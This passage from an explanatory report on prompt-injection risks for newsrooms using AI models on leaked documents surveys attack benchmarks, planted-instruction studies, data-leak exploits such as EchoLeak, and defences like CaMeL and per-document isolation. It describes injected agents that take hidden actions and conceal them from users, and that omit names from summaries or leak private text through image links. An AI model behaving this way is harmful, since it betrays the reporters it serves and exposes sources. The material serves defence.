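A fixed rule such as "wait for two origins" does badly on its own. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, it accepted 57 percent of false claims that an attacker had spread through ten copies. Their program recognised each copy 92 percent of the time, so it had a 57 percent chance (1 − 0.92^10) of missing at least one and counting it as a new source. The rule also rejected half of the true claims because they had only one source.

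All these methods can introduce errors of their own. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without planted text, and with and without a defence. Some defences prevented attacks but also caused the attacker's answer to appear in cases where it would not have appeared without the defence. An overall attack success rate can hide this because it measures only how often the wrong answer appears, not why. A newsroom that uses such a defence should run a set of questions with known answers both with and without it.

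### Agents that search again

An agent can look for more evidence after reading a planted passage, unlike an assistant that searches only once. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested ten agents on 120 shopping questions. They mixed 770 planted pages about invented brands into 72,039 real web pages. The planted pages contained false claims but no instructions. One version simply praised the brand, another placed the praise inside a plausible guide or review, and the third backed it up with ratings, certificates and reports spread over several pages.

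In runs where an agent saw a planted page, it recommended the invented brand 27 to 69 percent of the time, depending on the agent and the version. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended it in 30 percent of cases when the pages only praised the brand, and in 52 percent when they seemed to corroborate each other.

Bi and colleagues compared two of the agents with versions that searched once and read the top results in full. The agents that kept searching recommended fewer invented brands, but they weren't consistently better at recognising that the evidence was unreliable. An agent may therefore give a reporter a correct answer without mentioning that it came across something suspicious.

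Telling the agents to be cautious and verify claims had uneven results. It cut Claude Opus 4.8's rate with corroborating pages from 52 to 33 percent, but GPT-5.6's only from 47 to 43 percent. Across all ten agents, the instruction added 1.8 tool calls per question, increased token use by about 25 percent and made the answers slightly less useful. The agents found independent evidence about the brand in about 17 percent of runs, up from 2 percent. They found it equally often for all three versions of the planted pages, but were less likely to change their answers when the pages seemed to support each other.

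An agent may have less to check a claim against in a leak than on the web. If the only genuine document about a payment is a vague reply, more searches of the same leak may return only more planted copies. Searching a newsroom's archive or public records gives the agent evidence that the planter probably doesn't control.

More searches also give planted documents more chances to appear. Agents often reword a question before searching, but in the Enron tests the planted e-mail, prepared for the original wording, still reached the top five results in nearly every trial. *KidnapRAG* (2026) describes a set of linked documents that steer an agent's later searches towards the attacker's evidence. The attacker only had to publish documents, with no access to the agent's workings, and the method beat earlier attacks across several kinds of agent. Telling an agent not to follow references would be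 a poor defence, because genuine e-mails constantly refer to other documents that reporters want the agent to find. A log of which passage led to each new search would at least let a reporter trace the searches back to the document that started them.

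## How often models obey instructions found in documents

A model that reads a planted instruction may ignore it and answer the reporter's question as usual. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of injection attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. Rates published in 2026 range from zero to more than 90 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests, such as the attackers' skill and number of attempts.

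### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a three-week public competition. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, organised it with several AI developers and with British and American government institutes. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about one in 31. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

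Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary job, such as checking e-mail or fixing a bug in a program. The participant wrote part of something the agent would read while doing the job, and had to use that text to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In one scenario, the participant had to use a marketing e-mail to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent mail.

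In all but seven scenarios, the attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer, because that is usually all a user reads. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in these scenarios a language model then scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One criterion was always whether the answer concealed the injection and the action. The answer had to score above 7 on each. Agents often keep a log of their steps that could reveal an attack, but Dziemian and colleagues think these logs are too long and complicated for people to inspect.

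The concealment rule lowers the published rates, because an agent that obeyed the instruction but mentioned it to the user counted as a failed attack. But participants could also see the whole conversation before writing their injection, watch the agent's response and try again, which raises the rates. They submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging, and 13 percent of those succeeded, about four times the rate across all attempts.

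Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, since real attackers know less about their target. That seems too reassuring, because the rates are averages over participants of very different skill, and a few of them contributed a large share of the successes. Some attack templates also worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies, so a less skilled attacker could copy them.

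### Newer models, and newer attacks

Gray Swan has since built a benchmark from attacks submitted to its competitions, choosing ones that worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document released with the model on 24 July, gives results for 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 5.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5. The rate was 16.5 percent for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

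On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gave results for a larger set of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Fable 5.1 had a rate of 1.0 percent within 15 attempts. The best rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had 9.2 percent, and most others had between 24 and 53 percent. Opus 5's rate was 4.8 percent, so a newsroom that chose it in July for its 2.0 percent rate would have seen that figure more than double in less than six weeks. The 670 new attacks are the most likely explanation, since Opus 5 itself had not changed.

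An attacker that learns can do much better than a fixed list of attacks. Gray Swan's program Shade learns to write injections, and in coding tasks its older version succeeded in 2.68 percent of its attempts against Opus 5. A version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 90.93 percent, and with 200 attempts per scenario it succeeded in all 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained it on those same scenarios, which Anthropic calls a highly permissive test. Somebody planting a file in a leak would not have practised on the same scenarios, and a reporter's questions are not coding tasks. Even so, the result shows that a model that resists older attacks may still be vulnerable to newer ones.

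The stronger Shade also succeeded in 56.87 percent of its attempts against Fable 5.1, but every success came on a request that Anthropic's safety filter had passed to the older Opus 4.8. The filter does this with some requests about cybersecurity. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Leaked files about hacking might well trigger the filter, so a newsroom that pays for the most resistant model could sometimes get answers from a weaker one.

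### The latest models and the ones a newsroom can run itself

The newest figures come from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor. It plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. The attacks are designed to cause serious harm, including data theft and ransomware. With five attempts per case, the success rate was 2.4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. PromptArmor lists no result for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

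The margins of error are between 2 and 4 percentage points, so the order of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, for example, could be due to chance. The gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 is probably real. Anthropic's models led the comparisons that Anthropic published, but those did not include Gemini 4 or GPT-6. The two benchmarks give the same order for the models they share, with Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. PromptArmor's attacks succeeded more often than the other benchmark's against both models, in 10.0 percent of cases for Opus 5 and 33.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

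Open-weight models, which a newsroom might choose to protect a source, did worse on PromptArmor's test but can look very safe on an easier one. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces the company's own open-weight model, tested Beam and ten other models by planting the same message in content ranging from e-mails to web pages. The message was written as if the user were asking the agent to do the attacker's task first. The table compares four models on both tests and gives a range where Reflection used two sets of tasks.

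| Open-weight model | Reflection: one fixed message, one attempt | PromptArmor: varied attacks, five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0–0.2% | 31.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.4–0.6% | 30.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.0–0.1% | 37.1% |
| Beam | 3.1–3.6% | 72.9% |

Four extra attempts can't explain the gap, because even if Kimi K3 had a 0.2 percent chance of obeying each time, its chance of obeying at least once in five attempts would be only about 1 percent. The fixed message comes from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, so developers could have trained their models to resist it. Reflection warns that the test doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

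Some models failed even the easy test. GPT-OSS-120B, which is small enough for a newsroom to run itself, carried out the attacker's task in 32.5 percent of cases on one set and 38.6 percent on the other. A short policy in the developer's prompt telling the model to treat retrieved text as data cut these rates to 5.2 and 11.6 percent. The policy is free and worth adding, but an attacker who expects it can write an injection to get around it.

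A low rate can also mean that a model performs poorly at tasks in general. Nemotron 3 Ultra, another open-weight model, rarely carried out the attacker's task, but it completed only 22 percent of the users' tasks in one of the sets even without an attack.

### Ten hidden instructions in the example trove

A newsroom needs to know the chance that at least one hidden instruction in a collection will work. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

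1 − (1 − p)^k

The example trove has ten documents with hidden instructions. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1 percent for a single attempt, the formula gives a 27 percent chance (1 − 0.969^10) that at least one of the ten succeeds. At the September rate for Opus 5, 0.4 percent, the chance is 3.9 percent.

These figures assume the model reads all ten documents, as it would if a reporter ran a Cheatsheet recipe on the whole collection. A search might return none of them unless the attacker had tuned them to match the question.

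The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but Gray Swan's results suggest they aren't. The table compares the measured rates for 15 attempts with the rates the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Model and month of test | One attempt | Ten documents, by the formula | 15 attempts, by the formula | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 27% | 38% | 20.0% |
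| Claude Opus 4.8, July | 0.5% | 4.9% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

All five measured rates are below the prediction, though rounding could explain the difference for Fable 5.1. The gap is largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks probably work often in a few scenarios and almost never in many others. Extra attempts add little in either kind of scenario.

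Copies of a single text are the clearest case of attempts whose outcomes depend on each other. Suppose hidden instructions succeed 10 percent of the time on average. If every instruction works one time in ten, independently on each attempt, ten copies of one instruction have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. If one instruction in ten always works and the rest never do, ten copies have only a 10 percent chance. Someone who rewords the instruction each time does better, because the failure of one wording is weaker evidence that the next will fail.

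Results for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, are between those extremes. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. If the attempts were independent, the chance would have passed that level after eight. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, so the rate for one kind of work does not reliably predict the rate for another.

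A planted instruction can also have more than one chance to succeed, because the model reads the document again whenever a search returns it. Reporters asked the Times's Epstein engine about 4,500 questions in roughly four months. If searches returned each of the ten documents in the example trove for 20 questions, the model would read a hidden instruction 200 times. At 0.4 percent per reading, the formula gives a 55 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 3.9 percent if the model read each document once. The true figure would be lower because the model would be rereading the same ten texts, but a long investigation is still riskier than a single question.

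### What a planter without feedback can expect

Someone who plants instructions in a document never sees the model's response, so they can't adjust the wording as participants in the competition could. The benchmark provides some evidence of how much adjusting matters. Models that participants attacked directly tend to do worse on it because the attacks were fitted to them, so Anthropic now leaves those models out of its comparison.

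Gray Swan's single-attempt rates are probably the nearest published estimate of how often a planter would succeed after practising on some models and then having one try at another. They were between 0.1 and 0.5 percent for the Claude models in the table and 3.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for a leak may be lower, because the people who wrote the attacks knew what the agent was doing and which action they wanted, while a planter has to guess what the reporter will ask.

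A planter who correctly guesses which model a newsroom uses can practise on it. The provider of a commercial service might notice the attempts and close the account, but a planter can run an open-weight model at home and practise for as long as they like without anyone noticing. Using a local model therefore keeps the documents confidential but, unless the newsroom keeps its choice of model secret, loses some of the protection that comes from attackers not seeing how the model responds.

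### Instructions on real web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, April 2026) studied the instructions that people put on ordinary web pages, rather than those written for competitions, which attract people who are trying hard to win. Khodayari and Acharya searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet-connected machines for phrases typical of prompt injection. After checking the matches, they confirmed 15,387 injections on about 11,700 pages. In the main collection, about eight pages per million contained one.

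Few of these instructions resembled an attack on an investigation. About 4,000 were meant to stop AI systems from using a site's content, and about 3,000 were meant to expose automated visitors, for instance by making them produce a telltale answer. Roughly 1,500 were meant to manipulate somebody's reputation, which is closer to what someone planting material in a leak might want. About 70 percent of the instructions were in parts of the page's code that a browser doesn't display, and 95 percent of the instructions came from 54 templates.

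Khodayari and Acharya then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages with such instructions, using four versions of each page's content. Smaller models complied most often, up to 8 percent of the time, when they received plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the format preserved the page's structure, which presumably helped the models tell a comment or a header from the main text.

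This matters for document collections because text extraction often discards that structure. An e-mail's hidden comments, headers and body may all reach the model as one block of plain text. A newsroom could keep labels showing where each piece of text came from, though this would complicate the index. If a model had an 8 percent chance of obeying the planted instruction in each document, it would have a 57 percent chance of obeying at least one across ten documents, assuming the chances are independent.

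The 8 percent figure comes from clumsy instructions, many of which use phrases that developers have had years to train models against. Khodayari and Acharya found these instructions by searching for 3,963 known phrases, so they would have missed any with unusual wording. Someone planting instructions carefully would avoid those phrases and might succeed more often. Small models have done worse in other tests, such as the comparison of text and page images by Liu, Xu and colleagues.

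### Slanted summaries and missing names

Most of these tests count harmful actions, such as sending out private data or deleting files, partly because a program can verify them. Investigators also worry that a planted instruction will make a model's summary play down a payment or leave out a name. Logs don't show this, and the model might have left out the name even without the instruction. To measure the effect, researchers would have to ask the same question many times with and without the planted instruction and compare how often the name appears.

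The competition's e-mail scenario comes close, since a successful attack removes a message from a summary. But the agent also had to mark the message as read, and the overall rates include other tasks, such as shopping and programming. Khodayari and Acharya did test summaries, but their instructions mostly tried to replace the whole task. A reporter who asked about a contract and received random numbers would immediately know something was wrong.

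Scientific peer review is a closer parallel to the analysis of leaked documents. Some researchers have hidden text in their papers asking for a positive review, in case the reviewer relies on a language model. Like someone who plants documents in a leak, they want a slanted judgement that looks normal. Peer review is also easier to study because reviewers give scores, so it is possible to compare a paper's average score with and without the hidden request. Summaries of leaked documents don't come with scores.

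Murray searched conference papers for such requests, but the search doesn't show how far they would have moved a review. Even a reliable figure for reviews would probably be too high for leaked documents, because someone who puts a request in their own paper knows that the model will read that paper and be asked to assess it. Someone who plants a memo among 200,000 documents doesn't know what the model will be asked or which other passages it will see alongside the memo.

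Planted instructions might get a model to omit information more easily than to take a harmful action. Developers train models to be suspicious of instructions to send passwords to strangers, but a request to leave out a person's name can look like the privacy notices common in real documents. No published rate shows whether omissions are easier to cause, so a newsroom shouldn't assume that a model that obeys 1 percent of planted instructions to take harmful actions would obey only 1 percent of those to omit a name.

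### Whether the problem can be solved

Some people think developers are close to solving prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases this view on a test in which Opus 5 used a web browser. Attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios and never succeeded when Anthropic's "auto mode" was on. This setting scans incoming material for instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Without safeguards, 3.7 percent of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 31.5 percent against Opus 4.8.

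Zero successes in 129 scenarios is strong evidence but not proof, because a test of that size would have about a 5 percent chance of finding none even if attacks could succeed in 2.3 percent of such scenarios. In September, auto mode also stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios. But Anthropic had developed those attacks against the older Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by developing attacks against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on.

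OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved (also reported by The Decoder). David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached the same conclusion that month, because models receive instructions and documents as one sequence. Better training has since made successful attacks rarer, but models still receive both this way.

The two views are compatible if one uses "solved" to mean that successful attacks are rare and the other to mean that they are impossible. How much this difference matters to a newsroom depends on the attacker. The best commercial models now resist a stranger with one try so well that a forged memo is probably the greater danger. But the evidence favours David C's view if the attacker has time to practise. Less than six weeks after the results that had made the problem look nearly solved, the stronger version of Shade beat Opus 5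 in all 40 coding scenarios even with Anthropic's scanner checking the incoming text, although the scanner cut the success rate of its attempts from 91 percent to 18 percent.

Auto mode's record is also less informative for reporters than for people whose agents book flights or pay bills. Its second layer blocks dangerous actions, but a model that follows a planted instruction to leave a name out of a summary takes no such action. Only the scanner and the model's own training protect against that attack.

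## Limiting what a misled model can do

Even the most resistant models obey some injected instructions, so a newsroom also has to plan for what a model could do after obeying one. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A confidential leak is both private and untrusted, so an assistant meets the first two conditions as soon as it opens a file. The newsroom can still block outside communication, which Willison considers generally the easiest of the three to cut off.

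### How an answer can leak text

A model can send text out even if it has no e-mail or browser tool. Many chat programs display images in the model's answers by fetching them from web addresses the model supplies. An injected instruction can make the model include an image whose address contains text from private documents. When the reporter's program requests the image, the attacker's server records the address, including the text, and the reporter may see only a broken image.

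The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their e-mails and files. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs found it in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider only had to send an employee an e-mail containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and its search returned that e-mail, the instructions made Copilot put sensitive details from internal documents into an image address. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

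Microsoft had several safeguards against this. A classifier that looked for injections missed these instructions because they read like an ordinary business request. A filter that removed outside links from answers missed links written in a less common format. The program loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that would fetch pages from elsewhere. The instructions also kept Copilot from citing the e-mail, so the answer contained no sign of the cause.

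Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The company knew of no real attackers who had used it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection stealing data from an AI system in commercial use. However, Aim Labs had only demonstrated the theft, and Willison described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already reported in a dozen products. In a newsroom, a planted memo could trigger the same kind of leak as the e-mail. If the assistant can also read reporters' notes, it could leak the source's name.

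Lists of approved sites have since failed in other products. In January 2026, researchers showed that the e-mail program Superhuman could leak messages through Google's document site. Superhuman allowed images from that site, which also hosts forms that record whatever anyone submits. In July, Willison reported a hole in Claude's web tool. The tool blocked addresses that the model had composed but allowed links on pages it had already opened. A researcher built a site where the model's choice of links revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

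An agent that can send data only to approved destinations can still leak secrets to them, as Singh and Srinivasa (2026) show in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*. In their tests, an agent had to upload a status report to an approved service, and an injected instruction added a secret to the upload. A rule that checked only the destination let the secret through. A rule that also checked for complete lines from the secret file missed requests containing only part of a line. Accepting only one exact text blocked both attacks, but also blocked two legitimate reports with slightly different formatting. A more tolerant version accepted those reports and still blocked the attacks. Some of these tests had as few as four runs, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

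Most document analysis doesn't require the assistant to send anything, so a newsroom can avoid these problems more simply. It can display answers as plain text, with no images or outside links, and identify cited documents by number so that reporters open them from the newsroom's own copy. The computer running the assistant then needs a connection only to the model, or none if the model is local.

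### Removing tools before the model reads

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that some injections will succeed. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that apply this principle by restricting what the agent can do.

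For analysing a leak, the simplest choice is a model with no tools or network access. An injected instruction can still distort its answer, but only the reporter receives that answer. Some investigations need more, such as an agent that looks up companies in a public register. In that case, the point at which the agent loses access to its tools matters.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, examined this with computer-checked proofs about 25 small example agents. He compares each agent with a reference copy that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys instructions in a document. The agent is secure if an attacker can't use an injection to learn anything about the private data that the copy's behaviour wouldn't also reveal. Sending out a calendar therefore doesn't make an agent insecure if that is part of its task.

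Dongol proved that an agent is secure in this sense if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, it has permanently lost every tool an injection could use. The proof assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single tool call, that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance and that the attacker can't learn anything from the timing of messages. If an agent reads a malicious e-mail and then a secret while it still has its tools, it can leak the secret before they are removed. Giving a tool back while the e-mail is still in the model's context also allows a leak.

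To search the company register, a reporter could type the name into a separate session that has never read the leaked documents. Letting the agent write its own search query after reading them is riskier, because the query can reveal private text to whoever runs the search engine. Dongol's proof doesn't cover tools of that kind.

A reporter can also be asked to approve each outgoing message, but the approval has to cover the exact text. If it covers only the next use of the e-mail tool, an injected message can go out under that approval before the real one does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a draft can hide information in invisible characters, so even a careful reporter might approve a message that leaks something.

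### One document per reading

Removing tools prevents theft but doesn't protect the answer. If the model reads 20 passages together, an instruction in one of them can affect what it writes about the other 19. As in RobustRAG, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues have a separate copy of the model read each document, but they let each copy return only a constrained answer, such as yes or no. A malicious document can then falsify only its own record.

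Dekens lists suppressing names as one possible purpose of hidden instructions. Suppose a businessman's name appears in 400 documents in the example trove, and one of them contains a hidden instruction to leave him out. If an ordinary assistant retrieves that document along with 19 others that name him, it might obey and leave him out of the whole answer.

In the isolated design, each copy of the model records on a form whether the document names him, on which page and on what date. The software rejects anything other than a yes or no, a page number and a date. If the model obeys the hidden instruction, it enters "no" for that document. The other 399 readings don't include the instruction, so an ordinary program that counts the forms still finds 399 mentions. Even if all ten hidden instructions in the trove were in documents about him and all worked, the program would still count 390.

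This limit is less useful if the hidden instruction is in the most important document. If the memo containing it is the only one connecting the businessman to a bribe, the reporter will get 399 correct records and miss the bribe. An organisation that tampers with its own files before a leak would know which memo to put the instruction in.

The form the model fills in must also restrict what it can write. If the form includes a free-text summary and another model reads all the summaries, an instruction planted in a document can be repeated in the summary and affect the final answer. Quotations carry the same risk, so the model can instead return a page and line number, and ordinary software can copy the passage for the reporter to read.

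The design is expensive because a model has to read every document for each new question. The $500 estimate for one reading of the example trove rises to $620 if the form and its instructions add 300 tokens per document. At that price, the roughly 4,500 questions that reporters asked the Times's Epstein engine would have cost about $2.8 million. A newsroom would probably put its main questions on one form and use ordinary retrieval for the rest, even though planted instructions can still affect the whole answer in ordinary retrieval.

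### A planner that never sees the documents

Another design uses one model to plan the work and another to read the documents. The planner sees the reporter's request and writes a list of steps before either model opens a document. The reading model, which has no tools, stores its results under labels such as "contract total". The planner can use these labels in later steps, but it never sees the text behind them, because ordinary software fills in the values.

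Suppose a reporter asks the assistant to find a contract, extract its total and save the figure in a spreadsheet. An instruction in the contract could make the reading model return a false total, but it couldn't add a step that e-mails the contract, because the plan was complete before the model read the contract.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds a record of where each value came from. Its planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. Each value has labels showing its origin and who may access it, and the software checks these labels against a policy before it uses a tool (Tallam and Miller, *Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). A policy could, for example, stop the assistant from sending private text to an address found in a leaked document. CaMeL therefore guarantees that injected text can't add steps to the plan or move data in ways the policy forbids,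 even if the reading model is completely misled.

The guarantee depends on correct software. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a rival system, found that CaMeL stopped tracking untrusted values when a program inserted them into a longer text, and then treated them as trusted.

CaMeL's developers reported a modest loss of usefulness. According to Singh and Srinivasa, CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. Tallam and Miller give 67 percent, probably from an earlier version of the results. Later tests by developers of rival systems found much larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* tested CaMeL on banking tasks with the policy checks on and off.

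| Test of CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Its developers, all of AgentDojo | 77% | 84% with no defence |
| SecureClaw, all of AgentDojo | 29.9% | 60.8% with SecureClaw |
| The LLMbda Calculus, banking tasks only | 37.5% with policy checks | 67–71% without policy checks |

Both rival teams found that CaMeL completed far fewer tasks than its developers had reported, though both had an interest in showing this, and SecureClaw had to adapt its software for the test. The banking test, which used only 16 tasks, each run three times, suggests why CaMeL completed so few. Some requests, such as paying a bill described in a file, require untrusted information to control an important action, and the policy forbids that.

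The system in *The LLMbda Calculus* lets the planner approve the use of particular values before it sees any documents. It completed 65 to 75 percent of the banking tasks, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different request. CaMeL's tests included the same failure. Tracking where the data came from doesn't help when the user wants the agent to act on a document that is false.

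Newsrooms rarely use assistants to pay bills, so CaMeL's policies might block less of their work than the banking test suggests. The more serious limitation for them is that the planner can't choose its next search based on the documents' contents. An agent like the Times's Epstein engine is useful partly because it can follow a lead from one search to the next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about databases, where an agent that can't see the results can't judge whether they answer the question.

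A planner can prepare for several possible results in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner wrote branches for situations such as a pop-up blocking the page, and the agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. But false information could still push an agent into a branch that suited the attacker. In a search of leaked documents, the plan might include a harmless-looking branch such as "if there is no contract, stop". A planted text that makes the reading model report that there is no contract would then end the search without adding any steps to the plan.

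*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that may suit confidential leaks better. A hosted model writes a program to compare and summarise private contracts, but only a trusted local model reads them. Before the program runs, a compiler rejects it if it could send private text to the hosted model, a website or anywhere else unauthorised. The summary appears on the user's screen but not in the hosted model's conversation. A newsroom could therefore use a stronger model for planning without sending it the leak, although how well the documents are read would still depend on the local model.

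Odersky and colleagues tested two hosted models on 120 combinations of ordinary tasks and injected instructions, and with the compiler's checks on, no secret leaked to either. Without the checks, the injections made MiniMax M2.5 leak secrets in three cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The checks made more difference in 11 further trials where the user asked for the secrets, but those trials are less relevant to a newsroom, where reporters are entitled to see the documents. The protection is useful to a newsroom because it doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists a new attack. Odersky and colleagues say the system does nothing to stop wrong answers.

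Few newsrooms without their own programmers could adopt these designs today. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* says no mainstream agent software uses CaMeL or the split between a planner and a reader. Reading documents one at a time is much easier to set up, because a short program can send each file to an ordinary model and check the form it returns.

### Marking, ranking and filtering

Other defences, such as marking document text, training models to rank instructions and filtering out suspicious text, are meant to stop the model from obeying planted instructions. Willison is sceptical of filters that vendors say catch 95 percent of attacks, because 95 percent is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

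These measures all depend on a model or filter recognising the attack. Dongol's proofs show this for marking, which is secure if the model honours the marks and can leak if it doesn't. Attackers who adapt to such defences usually get through. In a study Dongol cites, they defeated twelve recent defences, including marking.

Better training and marking are still worth using alongside isolation, especially against an attacker who gets only one try. Isolation can confine the effect of ten hidden instructions to the records for the ten documents that contain them, but it doesn't protect those ten records. If training and marking cut the model's chance of obeying each instruction to 1 percent, the expected number of false records would be 0.1 instead of up to ten.

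### False statements and links between documents

No form of isolation stops a model from accurately extracting a false statement, such as the one in the forged memo about the March payment. Reading each document separately can even make the memo look like stronger evidence, as in the records for the question "Who approved the March payment?"

| Document read on its own | Record |
|---|---|
| E-mail asking whether anyone has approved the March payment | Not stated |
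| The consultant's invoice for March | Not stated |
| The chief executive's reply: "Fine by me, send it" | Not stated |
| Planted memo naming the finance director | Finance director |

All four records describe their documents correctly. But the chief executive's reply makes sense only alongside the e-mail it answers, so the planted memo's record is the only one that contains a name. An assistant that read the e-mail and the reply together could have identified the chief executive, or at least noticed that the documents conflicted.

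Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks can't be divided up in this way. They describe the loss of usefulness in their file search, database and e-mail examples but don't measure it. The loss is probably small for questions such as which documents mention a company, but it could be severe for questions about who knew what and when, because one message rarely contains the whole answer.

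A newsroom can compromise by having the model read small groups of related documents, such as an e-mail and its replies. With groups of five, the ten hidden instructions in the example trove could affect up to 50 records, and with groups of 20, up to 200, or 0.1 percent of the trove. Ordinary software should form the groups, because a model that has read the documents could be misled into grouping them badly. But if the software relies on subject lines or e-mail headers, a forger can copy them to place a planted message in the conversation they want to influence.

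## Checking the assistant's answers and finding what they leave out

Isolation limits how far a planted instruction can spread, but the reporter still has to decide whether to believe the assistant's answer. Assistants make mistakes even when every document is genuine, and researchers have measured those mistakes far better than the ones caused by planted material.

### Errors that need no attacker

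Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages for its claims, on a task like a small reporting project. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, nearly all news articles and legal papers. They asked five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to specific testimony with page numbers, and varied how many documents each tool received. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40 percent for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13 percent for NotebookLM.

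The tools more often presented a senator's opinion as fact, or described a document as "written for a general audience" when nothing in it said so, than invented names or numbers, which accounted for few of the errors. In one of the worst cases, ChatGPT presented the ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the cited document never mentioned. The tools also made up several quotations. The study is small, and one researcher judged all the answers. If the three tools were equally reliable, NotebookLM would still do this well about 7 percent of the time by chance.

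Omissions were the bigger problem in *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). Hilke Schellmann and a team asked four chatbots to summarise local government meetings, running every request five times. Three of the four did better than people in summaries of about 200 words, but in summaries of about 500 words the chatbots included only about half the facts that people did. Each long summary took a person three to four hours and a chatbot about a minute.

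Those tests used models from 2025. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. For the models from the three leading companies, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the cited page supported the stated facts in only 39 to 77 percent of cases. When the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

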